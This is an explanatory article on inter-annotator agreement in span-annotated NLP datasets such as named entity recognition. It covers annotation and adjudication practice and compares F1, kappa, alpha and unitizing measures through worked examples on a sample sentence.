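# Inter-annotator agreement in span-level NLP datasets: who annotates, how disagreements are resolved, and how far the labels can be trusted

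## How a span-level dataset is annotated

Span annotation means marking and labelling stretches of text to create data for training or testing software. A span is one continuous stretch with a start, an end and usually a label. The standard example is named entity recognition (NER), in which annotators mark names and label each one by type, such as person, organisation or location. Researchers in natural language processing also mark translation errors, false statements in news stories and the parts of legal arguments. Small groups of people do most of this work, and language models do some of it. Two people rarely mark a long text identically, so dataset makers often have more than one person annotate at least part of the text, calculate how similar the results are (the inter-annotator agreement) and settle the differences into one final version, the gold standard. Developers then treat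 that version as the correct answer.

Much of the theory of inter-annotator agreement was developed for a simpler task than span annotation. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe this task as a set of items, a set of categories, and annotators who give each item exactly one category. In their example, two people label each of a hundred utterances, already separated, as a statement or a request for information. A span annotator doesn't get a list of items and has to decide whether the text contains anything to mark, where it starts and ends, and what it is. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, call the simpler task pure categorization and, following the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, call locating the units unitizing. Most span datasets require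 both. Some also require other details. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, by Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), professional translators mark errors in machine translations and give each one a start, an end, an error category and a severity.

When annotators label a list of ready-made items, one can count how often both answered "no". This isn't possible when they select spans from free text. *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false spans in fake news, notes that span selection has no negative examples. A seven-word sentence contains 28 continuous spans, from single words to the whole sentence, and an annotator who marks one is unlikely to have considered and rejected the other 27. Annotators also have different habits. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) points out that some people merge neighbouring pieces of information into one span while others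 keep them apart, and that some include the surrounding words while others prefer short spans.

Annotators can agree that something is present but disagree about where it is. In *BAIT* (2026), a dataset of passages in news articles that may trigger cognitive biases, the same two annotators first judged whether each article contained a trigger for each of nine biases, then marked the passages. Average agreement was 0.53 for whole articles and 0.50 for spans, but these figures come from different measures and are not directly comparable. The biases' rankings are more informative, since hindsight bias had the highest agreement of the nine for whole articles and the lowest for spans.

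### From guidelines to gold standard

A project begins with a scheme, which lists the labels, and guidelines, which explain when each label applies and how far a span should reach. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, says they should be written down so that the annotation rests on knowledge one person can pass to another, not on what two colleagues happen to have in common. When the annotator is a language model, the guidelines go into the prompt. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), the prompt consists of the list of entity types, the guidelines, the text, and formatting rules, one of which requires every span to match the original text exactly.

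First drafts of guidelines are usually poor, and their problems become clear only when people try to use them, which is why projects run a pilot. In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 317 medical abstracts about prion diseases, which are rare and fatal disorders of the nervous system, with 31 detailed entity types. Two annotators independently marked 20 abstracts, reviewed their differences together and wrote the initial guidelines from what they had learned. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, advise filling a pilot with difficult cases, because a rule that changes late may force people to redo finished work. Xu, Hua and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomical Entity Recognition with a Hierarchical Framework Augmented by External Resources*, were more thorough than most. Their three annotators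 marked ten hospital discharge summaries, discussed the differences, and each wrote a separate set of guidelines. They repeated the cycle until their annotations roughly converged, then merged the three sets into one.

New annotators then need training, even experts, who may know the field but not the project's rules. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-study by Bayerl and Paul in which agreement rose with the intensity of training.

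The main annotation comes next, and the budget usually determines how much of the text gets double annotation, in which two annotators mark the same text independently. Artstein describes the usual way to save money, which is to test the process on a sample, revise the guidelines until agreement is good enough, and have one annotator do the rest. Klie and colleagues recommend that, ideally, at least two people annotate every item. In practice, the share of text with double annotation varies widely. Xu and colleagues had two annotators mark all 300 of their summaries, while the two privacy experts in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) both annotated 31 of 151 documents. In *PrionNER*, one annotator marked 151 abstracts alone and the other marked 96 alone, and these 247 were used to train models. Both annotators then marked another 70.

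Measuring agreement on only a sample is reasonable if the sample resembles the remaining texts and the annotation process stays the same, but the second condition is easy to break. Dao and colleagues kept refining the guidelines while the two annotators worked through the 247 abstracts, and measured agreement only afterwards, on the sample of 70. The resulting figure reflects agreement between two practised annotators using nearly finished guidelines. It is a less reliable guide to agreement on the abstracts they marked in the early weeks, although the team later applied its clarified decisions to those too.

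Agreement has to be measured before anyone resolves a difference, and between annotators who have not seen each other's work. Riley and colleagues had translators revise existing annotations, and in one document per language pair they added false major errors on random spans of one or two words that none of three earlier annotators had marked. The revisers deleted most of these but left 12.8 per cent unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8 per cent in English–German, where one translator kept 78.8 per cent. Some of the agreement between annotators who have seen each other's marks therefore comes from leaving those marks alone. Dao and colleagues measured agreement between independent annotators before resolving differences and found 81.78 out of 100, counting two marks as a match only if start, end and type were all the same.

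Adjudication then turns the several annotations of a text into one, called the gold standard. The two *PrionNER* annotators discussed their differences. For *The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER* (2026), two people annotated, and a third joined them to discuss every word with differing labels until they reached a consensus. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), the adjudicator compared the complete annotation files for each of ten court cases and chose the one that followed the guidelines better, without merging the files.

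Developers score models against the adjudicated labels, so a model's score depends on people's decisions about where a symptom or a diagnosis begins and ends. The *PrionNER* test set consists of 70 adjudicated abstracts with 1,806 marked entities. The best model that Dao and colleagues trained scored 80.46 out of 100 on the 31 detailed entity types, excluding entities that lie inside one another or come in several pieces.

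### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability, the extent to which other annotators would produce the same labels. Validity is the extent to which the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. But reliable labels can still be invalid, since two annotators may share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Similarly, according to Mathet and colleagues, an agreement measure gives the distance between annotators but usually not their distance from the truth.

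Some texts support more than one reading, so two annotators can differ without either being wrong. *Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies this human label variation in NER. For example, the name William Hill in a news text may refer to the businessman or to the betting firm he founded. Low agreement in such cases does not necessarily mean careless work, but a single gold label hides the ambiguity. Mathet and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of consensus rather than truth when annotation involves interpretation.

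High agreement on a wrong answer is the more troublesome case for users of a dataset, because the agreement figure doesn't reveal it. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) is an unusually clear example. Three clinicians independently marked names, dates, places and other identifying details in 2,434 nursing notes. A program then searched for details they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled the differences. Measured against this final version, one clinician found 81 per cent of the identifying details on average, two together found 94 per cent, and three found 98 per cent.

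An average pair of clinicians, then, jointly missed about 6 per cent of the details. In those cases they agreed that there was nothing to mark, and they were wrong. The final version may also contain errors, but it is good enough to reveal these shared misses, because whether a note contains a telephone number leaves little room for judgement. No comparable check exists for a dataset of, say, unsupported claims.

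Adjudication does not necessarily correct mistakes that annotators share. In the anatomical dataset of Xu and colleagues, the third annotator ruled only where the first two differed, so any mistake they shared went into the gold standard. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but expect few such mistakes because the two annotators agreed so closely. That inference is sound if the annotators err independently. But if the same guideline misleads both, or both skim the same kind of passage, their shared mistakes also produce close agreement. Errors do survive in well-known datasets. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.1 per cent of labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, the English news dataset on which much NER research relies.

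### Four kinds of disagreement

Peng and colleagues sort disagreements between two annotations into four types, adapted from an earlier scheme of six. The phrase "Leeds City Council" can illustrate all four.

| Type | Definition | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | same span, different label | "Leeds City Council", organisation | "Leeds City Council", location |
| Span | overlapping but different spans, same label | "Leeds City Council", organisation | "City Council", organisation |
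| Both | overlapping but different spans, different labels | "Leeds City Council", organisation | "Leeds", location |
| Missing | one annotator marks nothing | "Leeds City Council", organisation | no mark |

Tag disagreements often concern words that stand for two things at once. In the Bavarian texts that Peng and colleagues examined, annotators disagreed on how to tag the supermarket chain Edeka when somebody was going there, which made it both an organisation and a destination. A typical Span disagreement comes from *COPIOUS*, a biodiversity dataset, where one annotator marked "forests" as a habitat and the other marked "extensive forests". Both tagged the habitat correctly but disagreed on whether the adjective belonged in the span. A disagreement of type Both usually has a deeper cause, as in the table's example, where the annotators picked out two different things, a council and a city.

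Missing is the least uniform of the four categories, whose proportions vary between datasets. An annotator may leave a passage blank after thinking about it or without having noticed it, and the data look the same either way. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, every discrepancy between the clinicians arose because one of them had overlooked a word, and nobody disputed the word once somebody pointed it out. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026), a dataset of weaknesses in scientific prose, three annotators marked "multilingual BERT", the name of a language model, as an unsupported claim. The fourth marked nothing in the passage, which looks more like a judgment. Oversight is common even among professionals. When the translators in the study by Riley and colleagues reviewed their own annotations, they marked additional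 errors equal to 30 per cent of their original number in Chinese–English and 41 per cent in English–German.

### One sentence, two annotations

Li and colleagues use a small example to show how hard such differences are to quantify. The sentence is "I visited the NIH campus in MD", where NIH is the National Institutes of Health and MD is Maryland. It has seven tokens, the units (here words) into which software divides a text. Annotator 1 marks two locations, "the NIH campus" and "MD". Annotator 2 marks one, "the NIH campus in MD".

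The labels are the same and the spans overlap, so this is a Span disagreement, but it is unclear whether to count it as one or two, since annotator 2's single span overlaps two of annotator 1's. It is also unclear how serious it is. Neither of annotator 1's spans is identical to annotator 2's, so if only exact matches count, they agree on nothing. This difference matters for a program that counts the places people visit, which would get two from annotator 1 and one from annotator 2. But the only word they treat differently is "in", so somebody who wanted to black out every location in the sentence could use either version with almost the same result. Whether a fair agreement score is near zero, near one or somewhere in between may depend on what the spans are for.

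## Pairwise F1 and kappa: the two common ways to score agreement on spans

Pairwise F1 compares two annotators using the same score developers use to evaluate models. It treats one annotator's spans as the gold standard and the other's as a model's output. Kappa comes from the simpler task of labelling predefined items, so using it on spans requires first dividing the text into items, usually tokens. For the sentence about the NIH campus, pairwise F1 ranges from 0 to 0.89 depending on what counts as a match, and kappa on the seven tokens is 0.70.

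### The formula for pairwise F1

Let a be the number of spans that both annotators marked, b the number that only annotator 1 marked, and c the number that only annotator 2 marked. Annotator 1 then marked a + b spans in all, and annotator 2 marked a + c. If annotator 1 plays the gold standard, annotator 2's recall is the share of gold spans that annotator 2 found, a/(a + b). Annotator 2's precision is the share of annotator 2's own spans that also appear in the gold standard, a/(a + c). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

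F1 = 2 / [(a + c)/a + (a + b)/a] = 2a / (2a + b + c)

If annotator 2 is treated as the gold standard instead, precision and recall swap values, and so do b and c. F1 stays the same because b and c appear in its formula only as a sum, so nobody has to decide which annotator to trust more. The denominator is the number of spans one annotator marked plus the number the other marked, so F1 is the share of all their marks that have a match. If one person marks ten spans, the other marks eight and six match, then 12 of the 18 marks have a match and F1 is 0.67. For three or more annotators, researchers usually average F1 over all pairs.

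Some scores for models lack this symmetry. Mathet and colleagues describe a version of the slot error rate, an older measure for named entity systems, in which a wrong boundary or label adds half a point and a missed or extra span adds one point. The error rate is the total divided by the number of spans in the reference. The NIH sentence gets 1.5 points, half for the misplaced boundary and one for the extra span. With annotator 1's two spans as the reference, the error rate is 0.75, and with annotator 2's single span as the reference, it is 1.5. This difference may be acceptable when the reference is a gold standard, but it makes little sense when neither annotator is more authoritative than the other.

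### What counts as a match

Computing F1 also requires a rule for when two spans match. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, describes the strict rule, under which only identical spans match. If the spans have labels, the labels usually have to be identical too. In the NIH sentence, the two annotators marked no identical spans, so a is 0, b is 2, c is 1, and exact F1 is 0.

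Under exact matching, missing a name lowers F1 less than finding it but misplacing a boundary. If a text contains ten names and the annotators agree exactly on nine, the score depends on what happens with the tenth. If annotator 2 marks it one word short, each annotator has an unmatched span, and F1 is 18/20, or 0.90. If annotator 2 misses it, only annotator 1 has an unmatched span, and F1 is 18/19, or 0.95. A wrong label lowers F1 as much as a misplaced boundary because it also leaves both annotators with an unmatched span.

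Whether a boundary mismatch deserves such a penalty depends on the words involved. "Forests" and "extensive forests" name the same habitat, but "fever" and "no fever" are opposite findings. Nejadgholi, Fraser and De Bruijn (2020), in *Extensive Error Analysis and a Learning-Based Evaluation of Medical Entity Recognition Systems*, found that 25 per cent of one medical model's errors had the right label and a span that overlapped the gold one. They argue that such mismatches range from serious errors to acceptable answers, because the choice of span is partly subjective. Their figure compares a model with a gold standard, but mismatches between human annotators vary in the same way.

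The most lenient common rule accepts any overlap between two spans with the same label, but it must also limit each span to one partner. In the NIH sentence, annotator 1 marked two spans and annotator 2 marked one that overlaps both. If annotator 1 is gold and a program counts every gold span that overlaps something, it finds two matches for annotator 2's single span, and precision is 200 per cent. Counting matched spans separately for each annotator avoids this, but then all three spans have a match and F1 is 1, even though the annotators disagree about how many places the sentence mentions. One-to-one matching gives a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, so F1 is 0.67. The code of GATE, a text annotation toolkit, includes a "lenient" F1 that adds partial matches to the correct ones and divides the total by each annotator's number of spans.

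Overlap matching also requires a rule for which spans to pair. Mathet and colleagues describe a case in which one span by annotator A overlaps two spans by annotator B and fits the second slightly better, while A's next span overlaps only that second one. A program that pairs the best-fitting spans first makes one pair and leaves two spans unmatched, so F1 is 0.50. A program that makes as many pairs as possible makes two, so F1 is 1. The choice seldom matters when spans are short and far apart, as names usually are. It matters more for arguments or topics, which can run for several sentences and lie next to each other.

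One of several compromises between exact matching and accepting any overlap is to allow each boundary to be off by a fixed number of characters. "The NIH campus" ends six characters before "the NIH campus in MD", so a tolerance of five gives an F1 of 0 and a tolerance of six gives 0.67. This rule depends on length rather than meaning. Under either tolerance, "No fever" would match "fever" despite meaning the opposite, because they start only three characters apart, but "extensive forests" would not match "forests", because they start ten apart.

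Soft F1 replaces the yes-or-no match with partial credit, so that a becomes a sum of fractions. One way to compute the credit is to double the number of shared tokens and divide by the combined length of the two spans. For "the NIH campus" and "the NIH campus in MD" this gives 6/8, or 0.75. Doubling that credit and dividing by the three spans in the sentence gives a soft F1 of 0.50. Another way is to divide the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens that either span covers, which gives a credit of 3/5 and a soft F1 of 0.40. A paper that reports soft F1 therefore has to state its formula for the credit.

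Token-level F1 doesn't require matching spans. Here a, b and c count tokens, and each token was marked by both annotators, one or neither. In the NIH sentence, annotator 1 marked four tokens and annotator 2 marked the same four plus "in", so F1 is 8/9, or 0.89.

| Rule | What earns credit | F1 on the NIH sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | identical start, end and label | 0 |
| Tolerance of five characters | same label, each boundary at most five characters off | 0 |
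| Soft, shared tokens over all tokens covered | the fraction of text in common | 0.40 |
| Soft, shared tokens doubled over combined length | the fraction of text in common | 0.50 |
| Tolerance of six characters | same label, each boundary at most six characters off | 0.67 |
| Any overlap, one-to-one | same label, at least one character in common | 0.67 |
| Token-level | each token that both marked with the same label | 0.89 |

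All seven figures describe the same two annotations. The exact-match figure is more suitable when the labels will be used to count places, and the token-level figure when they will be used to redact them. Exact and overlap F1 are most informative together, because the difference between them shows how much of the disagreement is only about boundaries.

### Kappa, pi and alpha

Annotators who guess will sometimes agree. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people who label utterances at random as statements or requests for information will agree on half of them, or a third if there are three labels. Chance agreement also rises when one label dominates. If 95 per cent of the utterances are statements and both people guess in that proportion, they agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of the items, or 90.5 per cent, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than guessing.

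Kappa and its relatives subtract this chance agreement. If Ao is the observed agreement and Ae the agreement expected by chance, the coefficient is

(Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The numerator is the agreement annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, guessing gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. The coefficients differ only in how they model guessing.

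Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with 100 utterances. The two annotators agree that 20 are statements and 50 are requests, and they disagree on the other 30, so observed agreement is 0.70. In total, annotator A labels 30 utterances as statements and annotator B labels 40. The table gives their results for three coefficients and adds alpha, calculated with their formula.

| Coefficient | How a guessing annotator picks labels | Expected agreement | Value |
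|---|---|---|---|
| S | every label is equally likely | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Scott's pi | both guess in the pooled proportions, 35 and 65 per cent | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | each guesses in their own proportions, 30 and 70 or 40 and 60 per cent | 0.540 | 0.348 |
| Nominal alpha | as for pi, with a correction for small samples | 0.543 | 0.344 |

Few researchers use S, because a project can raise it by adding unnecessary labels. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing annotations. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that confusing two kinds of organisation might count half as much as confusing an organisation with a person. "Nominal" alpha treats any two different labels as equally far apart.

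In its nominal form, alpha is almost the same as pi. For both, expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the two annotators' pooled labels differ. The labels are drawn with replacement for pi and without replacement for alpha. As a result, alpha equals pi plus (1 − pi)/N, where N is the total number of labels (200 for the 100 utterances). The difference shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

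Artstein and Poesio's formulas show that nominal alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even with two annotators and no missing data, though some guides confuse them. James, for example, writes that they are mathematically equivalent in that case. Suppose that annotator 1 marks 10 tokens in a text of 100, and annotator 2 marks the same 10 and another 20. Cohen's kappa is 0.412, pi is 0.375 and alpha is 0.378. In a text a hundred times as long with the same proportions, kappa would still be 0.412, but alpha would fall to 0.375, the value of pi. Alpha and kappa are close only when one annotator uses each label about as often as the other does.

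The name a paper gives its agreement coefficient is an unreliable guide to which one was calculated. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended pi to more than two annotators and called the result kappa, so a "kappa" for three annotators is often a form of pi. Artstein and Poesio trace much of the later confusion to Fleiss's choice of name.

The right coefficient depends on what researchers want to know. When they double-annotate only a sample, they want to know how reliable the remaining labels are. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for this because both treat annotators as interchangeable and count one person's habit of marking more than the other as disagreement. Cohen's kappa penalizes that habit less because it calculates expected agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa for judging how far to trust the items on which two particular people agree.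 In their example, an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst agree less often than two like-minded analysts, but their advice is more trustworthy when both say "buy". In practice, the coefficients usually have similar values, and the difference shrinks with more annotators.

### Why token-level kappa approaches F1

In the NIH sentence, annotator 1 marked four of the seven tokens and annotator 2 marked five. They agree on six: the four that both marked, and "I" and "visited", which neither did. If each had marked tokens at random at their own rate, they would both have marked a given token with probability 4/7 × 5/7 and both have left it blank with probability 3/7 × 2/7. Expected agreement is the sum, 26/49. Kappa is therefore

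(42/49 − 26/49) / (1 − 26/49) = 16/23 = 0.70

Pi is 0.69 and alpha 0.71, so in a text this short the small-sample correction is enough to lift alpha above kappa.

Suppose the sentence belongs to a passage with another 93 tokens, none of which either annotator marks. The annotators still disagree only about the word "in", but observed agreement rises from 6 in 7 to 99 in 100. Expected agreement rises to 0.914, and kappa becomes 0.076/0.086, or 0.88. Pi and alpha also come to 0.88. Token-level F1 stays at 0.89 because it doesn't count tokens that neither annotator marked.

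Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that this happens generally. They considered studies in which experts search the internet or mark phrases in a text, where the number of negative cases is unknown. They proved that the average F1 over pairs of experts equals the average positive specific agreement, the probability that one expert marked an item given that the other did. They also showed that kappa approaches this value as the number of negative cases grows. F1 may therefore be a suitable measure of reliability for these studies, where kappa can't be calculated.

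The proof is short. Let a, b and c count tokens as before, and let d be the number that neither annotator marked. Cohen's kappa for two annotators and two categories can be written as

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

If we divide the top and bottom of the kappa formula by d, every term that originally had no d shrinks towards zero as d grows. This leaves 2a on top and (a + b) + (a + c) below, which is F1. Kappa rises towards F1 but never exceeds it. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives the same limit for tables in which one kind of disagreement never occurs. The NIH sentence is one such case, since annotator 1 marked nothing that annotator 2 left out.

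Kappa gets closer to F1 as the amount of unmarked text grows. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, uses a table with 227 shared positives and 31 and 50 unshared ones, giving an F1 of 0.849. With 192 shared negatives, kappa is only 0.675. With the other counts unchanged, the formula gives a kappa of 0.83 for 2,000 shared negatives and 0.848 for 40,000. When annotators mark at most one token in twenty, token-level kappa and F1 will usually be within a few hundredths of each other, so reporting both adds little. The two can differ widely when annotators mark half the text, as in dividing a judgment into the parts of its argument.

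The result depends on estimating chance from how often the annotators marked something. S, which treats "marked" and "unmarked" as equally likely regardless of what the annotators did, reaches 0.98 on the 100-token passage and would approach 1 as the text grew.

### High raw agreement with a low kappa

Suppose two annotators each mark 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text, with only 8 in common. They agree on 97.6 per cent of the tokens, but kappa is 0.39. Some statisticians call this kind of result a paradox.

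Artstein and Poesio explain it with a simplified case in which both annotators use a rare label equally often. Let δ be the share of items to which both give the rare label, and ε the share to which only the first gives it, which here equals the share to which only the second does. Then

kappa = δ/(δ + ε) − ε/(1 − δ − ε)

When the label is rare, the fraction after the minus sign is small. In the example, δ is 0.008 and ε is 0.012, so kappa is 0.40 minus 0.01. The main term, δ/(δ + ε), is the proportion of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. It also equals F1 for the rare label, since 2a/(2a + b + c) reduces to a/(a + b) when b and c are equal. Artstein and Poesio thus reach Hripcsak and Rothschild's result from the opposite direction, by examining kappa when one label is rare.

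They consider the low value justified. When nearly everything belongs to one category, annotators can usually agree, and even usually be right, without being able to tell the categories apart. Mathet and colleagues, following Krippendorff, give the example of 5,000 patients of whom five have a rare disease. If doctors cannot agree on those five, nobody should rely on their diagnoses, however well they agree about the 4,995 healthy people. This reasoning is particularly strong for span datasets, because people build them to learn which words are names.

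James mentions a popular remedy, Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose expected agreement is more stable when one label dominates. For two labels, that expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of marked tokens. In the example, p is 0.02 and AC1 is 0.98, close to the raw agreement. This may be what a doctor wants when healthy and ill patients matter equally, but on tokens AC1 mostly reflects the unmarked text, which counts against using it for spans.

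A better reason for caution is that kappa depends on very few decisions when a label is rare. If the two annotators in the example had agreed on one more four-token name, they would have shared 12 of the 20 tokens each had marked. Raw agreement would have risen by less than one percentage point, but kappa would have risen from 0.39 to 0.59.

An overall score can also hide poor agreement on a rare label. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 people and 10 laws, and their spans match exactly for 90 of the people and 2 of the laws. F1 is 0.90 for people and 0.20 for laws, but 0.84 when the counts are pooled. The GATE user guide recommends reporting positive and negative specific agreement for each category alongside kappa. For span data, positive specific agreement is the same as F1 for each label.

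### What is lost when spans become tokens

Token-level scores are easy to calculate, but they measure agreement on tokens, whereas the annotators chose spans. Mathet and colleagues list four problems with converting spans to tokens.

Token-level scoring treats adjacent spans with the same label as one span. Suppose a clinical note contains the words "nausea vomiting" with no comma. If one annotator marks two symptoms and the other marks a single two-word span, both have labelled the same tokens as symptoms, so every token-level score is perfect, while exact F1 is 0. A common remedy is to tag the first token of a span differently from the tokens inside it, so that the annotators differ on "vomiting". But this can also change the score for other spans. On the NIH sentence, the annotators would now disagree about "MD", which begins a span for annotator 1 and continues one for annotator 2, and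 kappa would fall from 0.70 to 0.58.

Token-level F1 can also penalize very different mistakes equally. Overlooking the one-word name "MD" changes one token, and so does leaving "the" out of "the NIH campus". Long spans also count for more than short ones. If both annotators mark an address of 20 tokens but only one of them marks five single-word names elsewhere, token-level F1 is 40/45, or 0.89. The NIH sentence gets the same score, although the annotators disagreed only about a preposition. Exact F1 on spans is 2/7, or 0.29, which better reflects that one annotator missed five of the six spans.

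Tokens that both annotators leave unmarked count as agreement. Mathet and colleagues object that dividing the gaps between spans into tokens creates items that no annotator considered, and that the more gaps there are, the better the annotators seem to agree. This is a serious fault in raw agreement, but its effect on kappa is limited because adding blank text can't raise kappa above token-level F1. Kappa is still hard to compare across datasets. Two teams with the same habits will get different kappas if one annotates whole articles and the other only the paragraphs that contain names, and a team could raise its kappa by adding pages with nothing to mark.

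Finally, a token can have only one category, so the table can't represent overlapping spans. If an annotator marks "University of Leeds" as an organisation and "Leeds" as a location, the token "Leeds" needs both labels. One could add a category for each combination of types, but *PrionNER*'s 31 entity types form 465 possible pairs. Calculating kappa separately for each type works as long as spans of the same type never overlap. Exact F1 can handle overlapping spans because it compares each span as a whole.

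The size of the unit also affects the agreement score. Mathet and colleagues note that one can cut a text into characters, words, sentences or paragraphs. If the unit is the sentence and the question is whether it contains a location, the two annotators of the NIH sentence agree completely.

### Does F1 need a chance correction?

F1 on whole spans avoids these problems but does not correct for chance agreement. Mathet and colleagues distinguish between scoring a system against a valid reference, where the share of correct answers can be interpreted on its own, and comparing annotators when no reference exists. F1 was designed for the first task, but comparing annotators also requires knowing how much agreement guessing would produce.

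*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a review of kappa-like measures, also criticizes F1 because it leaves out shared negatives and runs from 0 to 1. A neutral result, neither agreement nor disagreement, should therefore score near 0.5, while other coefficients would give 0. The review proposes replacing F1 with 2 × F1 − 1. This is too severe for span data. If two annotators each mark the same share p of the items at random, their expected F1 is p, which is 0.5 only if they mark half of everything. If each marks 5 tokens in 100 at random, their expected F1 is 0.05. A score of 0.5 would then be far better than chance, but the rescaled version would put it at 0.

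Hripcsak and Rothschild's result is the natural reply to the objection. If annotators leave a very large number of possible items unmarked, they will hardly ever agree by chance, so correcting for chance would change almost nothing. The number is very large if every possible span counts as an item, since a text of 200 tokens has 20,100 possible spans.

The reply fails when spans are easy to find but hard to label. Suppose both annotators mark the same n spans and give the same label to a of them. Then b and c are both n − a, and F1 reduces to a/n, the raw percentage agreement. If there are two labels and one applies to 95 per cent of the spans, two annotators guessing in those proportions would get an F1 of about 0.9. It makes sense here to report agreement on the spans' locations, and then to calculate pi or alpha for the labels of the spans that both annotators found.

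It also assumes that an annotator who guesses might mark anything, including "visited the" or "campus in". Real annotators, even careless ones, mark phrases that look like plausible answers. Suppose that a text of 200 tokens contains only 20 plausible phrases and that each annotator marks 10 of them at random. On average they will share 5, and F1 will be 0.50. Kappa over the 20 phrases is 0, as it should be for random choices, but kappa over all 20,100 possible spans is 0.50. Choosing between these values requires a model of where a guessing annotator would place spans, which gamma and other measures designed for unitizing provide.

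## Measures built for freely placed spans: unitizing alpha, gamma and random-span models

Several measures estimate chance agreement by moving the annotators' own spans around, so they don't need a fixed list of unmarked items. *BAIT* chose F1 over kappa for its spans because it had no such list. Krippendorff's unitizing alpha slides spans past one another, gamma shifts a whole set of annotations to the wrong place or the wrong text, and Li and colleagues scatter each annotator's spans at random. On the NIH sentence, these methods give values from 0.23 to 0.75.

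### Unitizing alpha

Every version of unitizing alpha keeps the form 1 − Do/De, but observed disagreement (Do) and expected disagreement (De) depend on lengths of text. Krippendorff published the first version in 1995, then a simpler one in 2013 because the complexity of the first had discouraged users. A French research group found an undesirable insensitivity in the simpler version. Krippendorff withdrew the 2013 version and set out the current ones in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (2014). Of these, Uα compares whole spans and ignores the unmarked text between them, while uα compares stretches of text whether marked or not.

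Uα measures the disagreement between two overlapping spans as the length of text that only one of them covers. If their labels differ, the length they share also counts, in full or in part depending on how different the labels are. A span that overlaps nothing counts as twice its length. In the NIH sentence, "the NIH campus" and annotator 2's longer span differ by two tokens, and "MD" and the longer span differ by four, so the observed disagreement is the average, 3.

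For the expected disagreement, imagine sliding one span past another, from first contact to last. If their lengths are a and b and their labels match, they share ab/(a + b) tokens on average, which leaves an average disagreement of (a² + b²)/(a + b). Krippendorff's formula covers every pair of spans, including two by the same annotator, and sums the numerators and denominators separately. The three spans in the sentence have lengths 3, 1 and 5, so

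De = (10 + 34 + 26) / (4 + 8 + 6) = 70/18 = 3.89

and Uα is 1 − 3/3.89, or 0.23. The value is low because the sliding considers only positions in which the two spans touch. Uα therefore shows whether overlapping spans fit together better than they would by accident, and gives no credit for finding the same region of a long text.

uα is closer to ordinary alpha on tokens. The annotators treat one token in seven differently, so Do is 0.143. Pooling their two versions of the sentence gives 14 tokens, nine marked and five unmarked. Ordinary alpha compares each of these with the other 13, which makes 182 comparisons, and 90 of them pair a marked token with an unmarked one. uα leaves out the 26 comparisons between tokens of the same span, since a span is a single decision and can't disagree with itself. De is then 90/156, or 0.577, and uα is 0.75, compared with 0.71 for ordinary alpha.

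uα differs from token-level scoring only by that small change, whose effect shrinks as the number of spans grows. If one annotator marks "nausea vomiting" as one symptom and the other marks it as two, uα is still 1, while Uα is 0.33 if there are no other spans. Unmarked text also affects uα much as it affects kappa. Adding 93 unmarked tokens to the NIH sentence raises uα from 0.75 to 0.88 and leaves Uα at 0.23.

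The length of the text therefore has to be right. *Krippendorff's Alpha-reliabilities for Unitizing a Continuum* (Mathet, 2016) documents free software that, by default, ends the text where the last span ends. If the 93 unmarked tokens came after the sentence and the user did not enter the full length, the program would report 0.75. The program also rejects any file in which one annotator's spans overlap, which rules out nested names such as "Leeds" inside "University of Leeds".

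The 2016 family has five coefficients. Besides Uα and uα, one measures only agreement on which text is marked, cuα measures only agreement on labels where spans intersect, and the fifth treats each label separately. Krippendorff's worked example has two observers, nine spans and numerical labels. uα is 0.34, while cuα is 0.46 if all different labels count as equally far apart and 0.74 if neighbouring numbers count as close. The observers thus had most difficulty finding the spans, and when they chose different labels, they usually chose neighbouring ones.

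Mathet and colleagues criticize the withdrawn 2013 version of unitizing alpha, which squared the length of every mismatch. A missed span of ten tokens counted 50 times as much as two missed spans of one token each. Squaring could also lower the coefficient when annotators agreed better on position. In one example, the annotators gave different labels to spans of length 100 that overlapped by 80, and the coefficient was 0.107. When the spans coincided exactly, it fell to −0.287, because 100² is greater than 80² + 20² + 20². The current uα adds lengths without squaring them, so the mismatch in this example falls from 120 to 100 when the spans coincide. A long missed span still counts for more than a short one, but only in proportion to its length.

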